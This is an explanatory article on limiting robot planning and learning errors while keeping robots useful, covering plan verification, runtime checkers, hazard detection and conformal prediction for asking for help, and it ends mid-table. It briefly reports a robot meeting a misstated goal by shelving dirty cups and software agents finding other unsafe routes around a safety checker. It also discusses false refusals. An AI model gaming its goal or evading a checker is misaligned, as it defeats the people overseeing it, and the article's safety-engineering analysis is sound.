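# Limiting a robot's planning and learning errors while keeping it useful

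## Planning errors, learning errors and how usefulness is measured

A robot that plans for itself turns a request into steps that no programmer wrote out beforehand. A robot that learns takes its movements from demonstrations or from trial and error. These abilities let robots work in rooms their designers never saw, but they also lead to mistakes that nobody programmed. Engineers limit such mistakes by checking the robot's plans, having it ask a person when it is unsure, making it refuse dangerous tasks, overriding its movements, restricting what it may learn, or stopping it altogether. Any of these limits can make the robot slower, more hesitant or more dependent on people. Working out how much usefulness a robot must lose under a given limit takes both mathematics and experiments.

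Most robots now at work hardly raise the problem of limiting planning and learning errors while staying useful. The International Federation of Robotics counted a record 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, when factories installed more than 600,000 new ones. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that most of these are single-purpose machines that repeatedly spray cars or assemble circuit boards. Makers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics.

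Humanoids are a newer category, and counts of them vary widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide count of 19,100, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. The market researcher IDC's figure is nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). An industry report covered in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) puts China's shipments above 40,000. The sources agree that shipments are rising. About 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for all of 2026. But these figures do not show how many robots plan for themselves, because a shipped humanoid may run fixed routines or follow a remote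 operator.

### The layers of a robot

A robot works in a loop. Sensors measure its body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller computes the motor commands, and the next measurements show what happened. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), outlines this loop, which current systems implement with several stacked models.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. In a demonstration that Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, someone tells a humanoid to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and sets it in place. A vision-language-action model (VLA), trained to turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motion, produces the movements. For jobs that last several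 minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, DeepMind adds a second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which works out the steps, passes each one to the VLA and monitors progress through the video feed. If a step fails, the robot can retry it without restarting the job, as Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

A model in that upper position is the planner, the part of a robot that chooses a sequence of steps towards a goal. A low-level controller, usually built with conventional engineering, sits below the VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends that this controller generate collision-free motion and regulate force, while a reasoning model at the top handles the meaning of the task. Perception, the work of estimating what is where, is spread across the layers. Cameras, touch sensors and joint encoders feed all of them, and the planner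 and the VLA interpret images separately.

"Planner" is better read as the name of a role than of a component, because one model can also do the work of several layers of the stack. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, October 2026) showed a general-purpose model steering a simple arm with commands such as "grasp" and "move until contact", with no VLA in between. The prompt includes an instruction to look again after a failed grasp before the next attempt.

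In the theory of learning, the state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what can happen next, such as the angles of its joints, where the can stands and how much water is in the can. Sensors reveal only part of the state; a photograph shows the can's shape but leaves its weight uncertain. An action is a command the robot can issue at a given moment. A policy is a rule, usually learned, that maps what the robot senses to its next action, so a VLA is a policy. A reward is a number that designers assign to what happens, such as +1 when the can reaches the bin and −5 when something breaks. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and collects rewards, and a training program adjusts the policy so that the total reward tends to rise. The goal is to find the policy π that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the reward at step t and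 T is the last step. Robots also learn by imitation, from recordings of people guiding a robot through the task.

### Two kinds of error

A planning error is a harmful or failed outcome that comes from choosing the wrong steps, even though the robot carries them out as planned. An example is a planner that has the robot put a plastic bowl in a hot oven. A learning error is either a mistake the robot makes while gathering experience, such as smashing cups during practice, or a wrong behaviour that training has put into the policy. For example, a policy trained only on demonstrations with steel cups may grip china just as hard, and this error will recur until someone retrains the policy.

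Robots can also fail in ways that are not planning or learning errors. A camera may fail to register a glass door, which is a perception fault, or a worn gripper may slip, which is a hardware fault. An attacker may disguise a dangerous instruction as an ordinary request. The designers may also have stated the goal wrongly. If they reward a robot for each cup on the shelf, it can shelve dirty cups and still meet the goal as stated. The remedies for these failures are, respectively, better sensors, maintenance, security and a better-written goal. Distinguishing between types of failure matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another, but they are not always easy to tell apart.

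Suppose the robot with the watering can knocks a vase off a side table with its elbow. Its plan was to walk to the table, lift the can, walk to the shelf and put the can down, and no step included the vase. If the vase was in plain view and the chosen route left no room for an elbow, this is a planning error, because a plan can be wrong by omission. If the route had plenty of room but the arm swung wide because nothing fragile ever stood near the path in training, it is a learning error. If the vase was clear glass and the cameras missed it, it is a perception error. If the designers rewarded only speed during training, the bad habit came from training, but more training would only strengthen it until somebody changed the reward.

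Gao and colleagues give a simpler example. A robot has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place, but its gripper closes without securing the cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date (a perception fault), the grip may have been wrong for that cup (a learning error), or the hand may have moved too late (a computing delay). The gripper ends up empty in all three cases, so only records from inside the system can distinguish them.

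In the third case, the robot puts the cup away still dirty. Every movement succeeded and the cameras worked, but the planner judged the washing finished and went on to the next step. This happens easily because current models have difficulty judging progress. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 on sorting video frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, and it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. The dirty cup is best treated as a planning error, because the robot carried out a wrong step correctly and a check on the plan could in principle have caught it. It could also be called a learning error, since the planner is a trained network and its poor judgement came from training, but it is more practical to classify errors by the choice that failed.

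One of DeepMind's tests gives a rough idea of how many failures come from the planner and how many from the executor. ER 2 directed three different executors: a real VLA, a simulated one, and a human operating the robot remotely. In figures reproduced in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), ER 2 scored 60.0% with the real VLA and 74.0% with the human. Replacing the VLA with a human therefore removed 14 of the 40 percentage points of failure. The other 26 remained, which points towards the planner, though operators make mistakes too. If anything, the comparison understates the planner's errors, since a person can correct for a vague instruction that would cause a VLA to fail.

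### What counts as useful

Most of a robot's usefulness can be measured with things one can count. The first is task success, the share of attempts that end with the job done. It varies widely between tasks, even for the same robot. DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics 2, using a five-fingered hand, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but 36% of attempts to screw one in. It succeeded in 44% of attempts at tying a rubbish bag, 40% at sealing a ziplock bag and 32% at a dustpan task.

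Those numbers also show why an evaluation has to report the range of tasks attempted. If the five requests arrive equally often, a robot that attempts them all completes about 49% of what people ask for. If it is restricted to unscrewing bulbs, its success rate rises to 92%, but the share of requests it completes falls to about 18%. A limit that makes the robot refuse tasks can always improve the success rate this way, so the rate means little without a list of the tasks attempted.

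Usefulness also depends on speed. A robot that pauses to check each step may finish every job and still be too slow to be worth having. For a robot in training, the equivalent measure is how quickly its success rate rises. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that, as training proceeded, its smaller on-device model's success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on one unfamiliar robot and from 6.7% to 53.3% on another. Restricting what a robot may try while learning could slow that improvement.

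Three further measures record how often limits on the robot take effect. The intervention rate is the share of steps at which a person, or a safety filter that replaces unsafe movements, changes what the robot would have done. The help rate is the share of decisions for which the robot asks a person for help. A false refusal occurs when the robot declines a harmless task. Lower is usually better for all three, but Gao and colleagues caution that although less human intervention may save money, a robot that goes without help it needs can become less safe or fail to finish its task.

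A published success rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials behind it. DeepMind's next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026, and the company reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. It did not disclose how many trials there were or how long they lasted, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes. A 96% rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to 99% in the first case and from about 95% to 97% in the second. Success rates also go out of date quickly. Success at closing a toolbox rose from 0% with the earlier baseline model to 93% with the new one, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). As a robot gets better at a task, a limit that once barely affected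 its usefulness may start to reduce it substantially.

### Misses and false alarms

Nearly every limit contains a detector that classifies a plan, request or movement as acceptable or unacceptable. The detector can miss something dangerous and let it through, or raise a false alarm and block something harmless. Misses show up as accidents, while false alarms show up in measures of usefulness as needless interventions, needless questions and false refusals.

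Detectors commonly produce a score, and the designer picks a threshold above which the robot must not proceed. If 10 of 1,000 proposed movements are dangerous, a detector with a low threshold might catch 9 of them but also block a tenth of the 990 harmless ones, which is 99 false alarms. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms to 20, but the detector would then catch only 6 of the dangerous movements. Because the scores of harmless and dangerous movements overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and moving it reduces one but increases the other. Reducing both requires a detector that separates the two groups better, through better sensors, a better model or more time to compute.

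Even at the cautious setting, only 9 of the 108 blocked movements in the example were dangerous, because dangerous movements were rare. People who see a robot stop about a dozen times unnecessarily for each necessary stop are apt to switch the detector off. Engineers call a limit permissive if it blocks few safe actions and conservative if it blocks many.

### Small errors over long tasks

How strict a limit needs to be depends heavily on how many chances the robot has to go wrong. If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure spoils the whole task, then the task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The probability falls to 37% at 100 steps and to 13% at 200 steps, a number within the "hundreds of decisions" that Parada describes. For a 200-step task to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. Rachman and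 colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements in a working day will make 100 mistakes, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot never recovers, so real robots can do better or worse than it predicts. As Gao and colleagues observe, a failure may damage an object or leave the robot somewhere the original plan cannot continue from. Later steps then become more likely to fail. Recovery, however, makes success much more likely. If the robot notices four in five failures and retries the failed step once, with the same 99% chance of success, each step succeeds about 99.8% of the time, and the chance of completing the 200-step task rises from 13% to about 66%.

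Four in five is a realistic figure. According to the numbers Utomo reproduces, ER 2 was right 82.4% of the time when judging from video whether a task had succeeded, though that score combines missed failures with successes mistaken for failures. Mistaking a success for a failure usually leads only to a needless retry. After a missed failure, the robot continues to the next step, where it may try to place a cup it is not holding.

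## Checking a plan before it runs and after it changes

A plan can work in a hundred trials and still contain a fault, because each trial follows only one of the paths the plan allows. Plan verification, a method from software and circuit design, examines all of the paths before the robot moves. It determines exactly, but only, whether the plan can ever break a specified rule.

### Model checking

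To verify a plan, engineers first write it as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states connected by arrows. Each state is a stage of the job, and each arrow's label gives the actions that lead from one stage to the next. A plant-watering robot might have the states FILLING, CARRYING and POURING. If two arrows leave CARRYING, one for an open balcony door and one for a shut door, the plan allows both transitions.

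Engineers also need to state the rule exactly, usually in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and p U q means that p holds until q happens. "Never walk while the tap is running" becomes □¬(walk ∧ tap-running). This is an invariance property, which forbids something at every moment. "Whenever the robot turns the tap on, it later turns it off" becomes □(tap-on → ◇tap-off), a response property, which requires a response to every trigger.

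Model checking searches every state the plan can reach. The program starts at the initial state, follows each arrow and records the states it has visited. For an invariance property, it looks for the forbidden action. For a response property, it looks for a loop that the robot could enter after the trigger and repeat forever without giving the response. The search ends because the number of states is finite, even if the plan allows infinitely many runs. The program returns either "yes" or a counterexample, which is a sequence of actions that breaks the rule.

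### Weld and Etzioni's two constraints

Checking a plan for harm requires a definition of harm. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a real planner could obey a similar law. They imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

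"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" proposed two constraints on plans. The constraint dont-disturb(C) requires that if C is true at the start, it is also true after every action in the plan. The constraint restore(C) requires only that if C is true at the start, it is true when the plan ends, unless the goal itself makes C false. If C is "the highway is clear", a robot under dont-disturb may not block the road even for a minute. Under restore, it may park a steamroller there while it works but must drive it away afterwards. Both constraints protect only what was true at the start, so the robot need not clean up after anyone else.

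A dont-disturb constraint overrides a person's order, but an order overrides a restore constraint. For example, the robot does the job even if the only way to do it leaves a drawer open.

The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan, comparing every effect of the action with every constraint. Weld and Etzioni's example is a software agent that has to free disk space, under the constraint that every file must either stay on the disk or have a copy on tape. Deleting an uncopied file would break the constraint, and the planner has four possible responses:

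- Disavow the harm, if the effect was already true at the start and the action changes nothing.
- Confront it, if the harm follows only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false.
- Evade it by satisfying the constraint another way, here by copying the file to tape first.
- Refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Evasion contributes the most to the agent's usefulness. The user gets the disk space and loses only the time a backup takes. The agent refuses the whole request only if every route fails.

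The test is fast, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. It is harder to predict whether the test will speed up or slow down the rest of the search. Ruling out actions leaves fewer plans to consider, but the remaining safe plan may be much deeper in the search, and the planner may never find it. Tidying can also fail, because the planner works out how to reach the goal before it considers how to clean up. It can therefore choose a method that leaves a mess nothing can remove, even when a clean method was available. Reconsidering the first choice would fix this, but could require an exhaustive search.

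Weld and Etzioni supported these ideas with analysis and examples rather than measured trials. They assumed that the planner has complete information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world and that every action has predictable effects. They also left the "inaction" half of Asimov's law largely unresolved. They suspected that a robot that guarded people against their own mistakes would be extremely annoying and might spend all its time looking for danger instead of working.

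### Plans that change after the check

A robot that learns keeps changing its plan, and any change can undo what an earlier check established. Gordon (2000), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, took up this problem in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*. She wanted agents to be adaptive, because no designer can foresee every circumstance; predictable, because learning can have unwanted side effects; and timely, because an agent in the field may have to act before a slow proof is finished. The danger of a sensible local change was already known. In 1991, AT&T connected its own generators to New York's overstretched electricity grid. A local overload cut AT&T's power, and the failure spread through national communications until air travel across the country stopped.

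In Gordon's approach, designers or a learning program running in simulation produce an agent's first plan, and a model checker verifies it before the agent goes into service. Each time the agent adapts the plan in the field, it verifies the plan again and carries on if the rules still hold. If they do not, the agent repairs the plan or tries a different change. Gordon left the repair methods to later work and concentrated on making re-verification fast.

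An agent can skip verification after a change that is already known to be safe. Gordon classified the small edits, or learning operators, from which an agent can build larger changes, and proved which of them can never break a rule that the plan already obeys. Let L(S) be the set of all action sequences that plan S permits. The plan satisfies a property if every sequence in L(S) satisfies it. Deleting an arrow, or narrowing the condition on it, gives a new plan S′ that permits only sequences S already permitted, so L(S′) ⊆ L(S). If every sequence in L(S) obeys the rule, so does every sequence in L(S′). This proof covers any property that temporal logic can express.

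Adding an arrow or widening the condition on an existing one can allow new sequences, so the proof no longer applies. Other edits move a condition from one arrow to another. If the second arrow already exists, or leads back to the state it starts from, the edit makes no new action reachable, so a "never" rule still holds. A response rule may fail, because the agent may now be able to repeat one action forever without reaching the required response.

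| Learned change | "Never p", single plan | "Every p leads to q", single plan | Either rule, when agents learn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or an action; narrow a condition | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move a condition to an existing arrow, or to staying put | Preserved | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Add an arrow; widen a condition; move a condition to a new arrow | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

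The last column is stricter because rules about teamwork apply to the combined plan, in which each state combines the individual agents' states. An edit that looks harmless in one agent's plan can allow a new combination of states.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's running example shows how this happens. On another planet, a far rover F collects samples and passes them to an intermediary rover I. Rover I takes them to a lander L, which transmits data to Earth. Rover I is either RECEIVING or DELIVERING, and the lander is TRANSMITTING, PAUSING or RECEIVING. At each step, all three act at once, observe one another's actions and move to their next states. Rule P1 forbids rover I from delivering while the lander is transmitting: □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit).

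Rover I can deliver only in DELIVERING, and the lander, L, can transmit only in TRANSMITTING, so P1 fails only if the two are in those states at the same time. Suppose F starts in COLLECTING, I in RECEIVING and L in TRANSMITTING. In the first step, F delivers, I receives and L transmits. I then moves to DELIVERING, and L moves to RECEIVING because it has seen I receive. In the next step, I delivers and L receives, as intended. L goes back to TRANSMITTING only when I is in RECEIVING or returning to it, so I is never in DELIVERING while L is in TRANSMITTING. Gordon's model checker confirmed that the combined plan satisfies P1.

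Now the lander learns to keep transmitting under the condition that used to send it to RECEIVING, perhaps because it has a backlog of data. It deletes the arrow from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING and moves the condition to a loop at TRANSMITTING. This edit preserves every "never" rule within the lander's own plan. But when F delivers, I receives and L transmits in the first step, as before, rover I still moves to DELIVERING while L now stays in TRANSMITTING. Rover I can then only deliver, and the lander may transmit again. If it does, P1 fails on the second step, and these two steps are the counterexample.

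A second rule, P2, also fails. It requires the lander to receive at some point after F has delivered. While the lander transmits, rover I stays in DELIVERING and the lander stays in TRANSMITTING, so the same step can repeat forever.

If the lander's transmitter broke and the lander deleted its transmit action, nobody would need to check P1 again. In general, the edits that never need a new check are those that only remove options, but much of the value of learning comes from new ones. Gordon requires a separate test that an edited plan still permits some behaviour, but a plan can pass that test and still not be very useful.

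### Faster rechecks

For edits without a guarantee, Gordon wrote programs that recheck only what the edit could have affected. After a general change, the search starts from the combined states that contain the altered state, follows the altered action, and then checks everything that can come after it. If the agent has only widened a condition in a single plan, checking a "never" rule just requires testing whether the newly permitted action is forbidden.

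She timed these programs on random plans for three agents with 45 states each, which gives 45³ = 91,125 combined states. After a general change, the average time to update the combined plan and check it fell from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds for a response rule and from 0.40 to about 0.002 seconds for a "never" rule. The largest speed-up, nearly half a billion times, was for checking a response rule after a condition in a shared plan was widened. The full check took 2,871 seconds (about 48 minutes), and the quick test took 0.000006 seconds.

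The comparison somewhat favors the quick test, which returned only a verdict, while the full check found every violation, an average of more than 12,500 per run, and each one set off a further search. The quick test never approved a bad change, but it rejected many good ones. False alarms made up a third of its verdicts on plans built from 25-state agents and half on plans built from 45-state agents. Gordon argued that this was acceptable because an agent could try a long series of other changes in the time one full check takes. That works if some other change is about as useful as the rejected one.

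### Checking plans that a language model writes

Gordon's agents had plans with explicit states and transitions between them, but a language model writes its plan as text, often one step at a time, in response to a request that nobody anticipated. A checker can still test such a plan if someone writes the rules formally and a program tracks the facts those rules mention, such as which objects the robot is holding.

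Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built such a checker. A person writes a rule in English, for example that the robot must not pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge. A language model translates it into temporal logic, here ¬grabbed(pie) U in(fish, fridge), and an expert checks the formula. Software combines all the formulas into one finite-state machine. Each time the planner proposes a step, the program advances this machine. If the step would break a rule, the program removes it, and a language model explains the violation in a message that the planner receives before it tries again. The planner thus does the repair that Gordon had left open. (Shields apply similar logic to low-level movements.)

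The researchers tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each, using GPT-4. One set of rules concerned only the order in which the robot visited rooms, and the other also covered handling objects. "Safe" in the table means the robot broke no rule during the run.

| Planner | Rooms: success | Rooms: safe | Objects: success | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
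| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, translation unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, translation checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Success and safety are separate counts, so a run could succeed while breaking a rule. At most 56% of runs were both successful and safe with the original rules in the prompt, compared with at least 98% with the checked formulas. On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, the planner with the rules in its prompt succeeded in 98% of runs and was safe in 34%. Adding the chip kept success at 98% and raised safety to 100%, although the researchers tested only two tasks, running each twice.

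The robot therefore completed almost as many tasks with the check as without it, but the conditions were favourable. Yang and colleagues chose simulated tasks that the robot could complete without breaking any rule, and they gave the planner a worked example of each. When they set rules that contradicted the task, the system stopped without entering an unsafe state, while the planners without the chip continued and broke the rules.

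Later systems also show gains, with varying drawbacks. In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026), a language model planned a two-robot assembly job with three parts and two rules. Its plans satisfied 50% of the rules without the check and 92.5% with it, after an average of 1.8 repair attempts. *SLoSa* (2026) describes a stricter check for a desktop robot arm that rearranged blocks. In 30 trials per planner, the verifier accepted 17 plans from one planner and 19 from the other, and the arm carried out only those. More than a third of the requests therefore led to no movement. *SafeInferCom* (2026) checks plans while the model is still writing them, but it accepts valid plans that contain unnecessary actions.

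A planner may not find a good alternative when a checker rejects its steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with software agents that handled transactions. A checker blocked 94% of their unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review calls this loss the verifier tax. The finding comes from only one study, which did not test robots, but it is a reason to count safe completions rather than blocked actions.

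A verified plan can still be unsafe. The rules may omit a harm that matters, the model may behave differently from the world, the formulas may not mean what people intended, or the verification may finish after the robot has to act.

### Missing rules

Suppose a robot slices raw chicken, cooks it and then chops salad on the same unwashed board. It has the knife in its hand and the food in reach, so a checker that tests only whether each step is possible will accept the plan. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call this kind of mistake a latent failure, unlike an immediate failure, which blocks the next step. They built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects that also tracks contamination and appliances left on. They then had six language models plan 100 cooking tasks.

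The best model produced 17 error-free plans out of 100, though newer models may well do better. Depending on the model, between 29 and 56 of the 100 plans contained a latent failure, and between 20 and 45 contained one that no later step could undo. GPT-5.4, planning on its own, averaged 1.75 immediate and 1.11 latent failures per plan. When it received feedback after every step, immediate failures fell to 0.06, but latent failures rose to 1.98 and the number of error-free plans dropped from 13 to 10. The feedback covered only visible errors, and the actions the model added to correct them created more opportunities for hidden ones.

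Lu and colleagues reduced both kinds of failure by instructing the model to predict the effects of each action, look for hazards and revise the action if necessary. With these instructions, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.47 immediate and 0.34 latent failures, and 54 plans were free of errors. Tracking the state of the kitchen without looking for hazards did not help with contamination and left latent failures at 1.13, whereas looking for hazards without tracking halved them to 0.55.

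Even SIMMER's simulator can detect only the hazards its designers included, and a home contains many more. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot may follow a verified plan that keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher and still pull the pitcher off the table by moving the lamp.

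*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person being served. The system matches each hazard to a library of preventive rules. If a hazard has no matching rule, the robot does not start until someone adds one. This delays some tasks that might otherwise have caused accidents, but it doesn't protect against hazards the language model fails to identify.

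Missing rules allow harmful plans, and rules that are too broad exclude good ones. Weld and Etzioni noted that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a dont-disturb constraint on intact eggs would rule it out. They had no efficient way to express "use no more eggs than necessary".

### A model that does not match the world

Yang and colleagues achieved their 100% safety rate in a simulator that directly supplied facts such as each object's location and whether a door was open. A robot in a house has to infer those facts from its sensors. If the rule "use this knife for salad only after washing it" relied on video judgements as accurate as those of Google DeepMind's ER 2, the robot would be wrong about the washing more than one time in six, and it could contaminate the food when it mistook a dirty knife for a clean one.

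A robot's record can also become outdated, or the robot may record something before it is true. In another of Tsai and colleagues' examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. Later someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. Its task record may list the cloth as clean, and the folded fabric hides any remaining paint. They recommend keeping the restriction until the robot has new evidence about that cloth. This is safer, but it requires an extra inspection or a search for a cloth that the robot knows is clean.

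The model omits some physical details. On the *SLoSa* arm, an accepted plan broke none of the encoded rules but failed because the arm placed things too imprecisely. Gordon's method has a similar gap, since it handles neither deadlines nor probabilities. For example, a plan that turns the stove off next week satisfies □(stove-on → ◇stove-off), because the formula only requires the stove to be turned off eventually.

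### Mistranslated rules

The Safety Chip results give the clearest measure of how much harm bad translation does. When nobody checked the formulas, safety in the room tasks fell from 100% to 84%, and success fell from 98% to 76%. A wrong formula can permit a step the person meant to forbid, forbid one they meant to allow, or do both.

The rate of translation errors depends heavily on what the model has to translate. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated English into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, and only 24.8–34.2% of the results had the right meaning. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) reports much better results for a system that uses GPT-5. The model's formal plan led to a workable controller in 91.4% of runs, and in 87.9% the controller also did what the original request asked. So about 4% of the workable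 controllers met their formal specification but still did the wrong thing, an error that a checker cannot catch if it uses only the specification.

Translation failures can also make a robot useless without causing harm. In the SIMMER kitchen, Lu and colleagues tried a method that translates each request into PDDL and passes it to a conventional planner. It produced no plan for any of the 100 tasks.

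Yang and colleagues solved the problem with expert review, which worked partly because checking a formula is easier than writing one. Expert review suits a factory whose rules change a few times a year, but a household that makes up rules as it goes has no logician to consult. Replacing the expert with a second language model would bring back the chance of error that the expert removed.

### Verdicts that come too late

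The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 combined states, and a fourth raises the total to about 4.1 million. Small problems can be verified quickly, as with the assembly plan for two robots, which took 0.10 seconds. With larger problems, the robot must either wait for the result or act without it.

Checking one step at a time is much faster, but it does not look as far ahead. The Safety Chip accepts a step if, according to its formulas, the rules can still be satisfied afterwards. Suppose a rule requires the robot to put the post on the office table after shelving a book. The Safety Chip will let the robot shelve the book even if the post is locked in a drawer the robot cannot open, because the formula can still be satisfied logically. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring, which checks actions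 as the agent proceeds, is the most mature way to enforce rules. It cut unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

Gordon suggested a compromise in which the agent acts at once if a change passes her quick test and runs a slower, more thorough check only if it fails. Checking approved changes then takes almost no time, and the agent can recover good changes that the quick test wrongly rejected. It still has to wait for the slower check on those changes, and in her largest experiment the slower methods took 40 minutes or more.

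## Asking a person when the plan is uncertain

A checker can confirm that a plan breaks no rule, but it cannot determine which of two bowls a person meant. The robot has to guess, which may be wrong, or ask, which takes up somebody's time, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a cooking robot has to choose between two similar jars. If it adds the wrong one, somebody spends 50 minutes remaking the dish. Answering a question from the robot takes one minute. Let p be the chance that the robot's preferred choice is wrong, L the loss from an error and c the loss from asking a question. The average loss from acting without asking is pL, so the robot should ask when pL > c, or p > c/L. Here c/L is 1/50, so the robot should ask whenever the chance of error is above 2%.

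The threshold depends on how quickly and reliably the person answers. If the person is in the garden and takes ten minutes to reply, delaying dinner, c is 10 and the threshold rises to 20%. If the person gives a wrong answer with probability h, the expected loss from asking is c + hL, and the robot should ask only when p > h + c/L. One wrong answer in a hundred raises the original threshold from 2% to 3%.

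The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the decisions to which the robot assigns a 2% chance of error should turn out wrong. Suppose a planner estimates a 1% chance of error on each of 1,000 decisions but is wrong on 100 of them. The robot never asks, and the errors waste 5,000 minutes, while asking about every decision would have taken 1,000. If the planner instead estimates 5% but is wrong on only 4 of the 1,000, the robot spends 1,000 minutes on questions to prevent errors that would have wasted 200.

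Language models often don't meet this requirement. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) used a small language model to plan a robot's moves in a grid world. Before any training on the task, the model gave a high confidence score to a wrong action on every test question.

### From confidence scores to a set of answers

Conformal prediction can use unreliable scores to produce a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, without changing the individual probabilities. The common version, split conformal prediction, is named for splitting off some examples for calibration and keeping them out of training.

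Take 99 past requests for which people have marked the right next step, and a target of at most 10% errors. For each request, record how poorly the model did on the right step:

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the right step

A confidence of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If this is 0.7, then for each new request the robot keeps every option with a score of 0.7 or less, which means a confidence of at least 0.3.

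The right step for the new request also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. Put it in line with the other 99. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. Whenever it is, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old scores, and the robot keeps the right step. With N calibration examples and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. (Tied scores can only raise the chance of keeping the right step.)

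This argument holds even when the model is poor. A poor model gives low confidence to right answers, which raises the threshold and lets more options into the set. The error rate stays at its target, but people have to answer more questions. Stricter targets also need more data. For a 1% error rate with 99 examples, the threshold is the largest score, and with fewer examples the robot has to keep every option.

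### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) builds this method into a planner called KnowNo. A language model reads the request and a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, for a step not on the list, and has the model choose a letter. It uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against long answers, since a sentence's probability tends to fall with every added word.

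The robot acts on an option if it is the only one that passes the threshold, and asks a person if several pass. For "place the bowl in the microwave", the robot's confidence is 0.48 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one. Both pass the 0.3 threshold from the example above, so the robot asks which bowl to use. The person picks an option, supplies the missing step if option E is correct, or halts the robot if the right option is absent.

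In a plan with several steps, each step changes what the robot faces next, so the cases are no longer independent. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as one example and give it the lowest confidence assigned to any of its correct steps. If those confidences are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the sequence gets 0.4. All three steps pass any threshold that the sequence passes, so the guarantee covers the complete plan.

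The researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a 75% success target, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with an 85% target. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a limit. The researchers tuned this limit so that Simple Set matched KnowNo's planning success.

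| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
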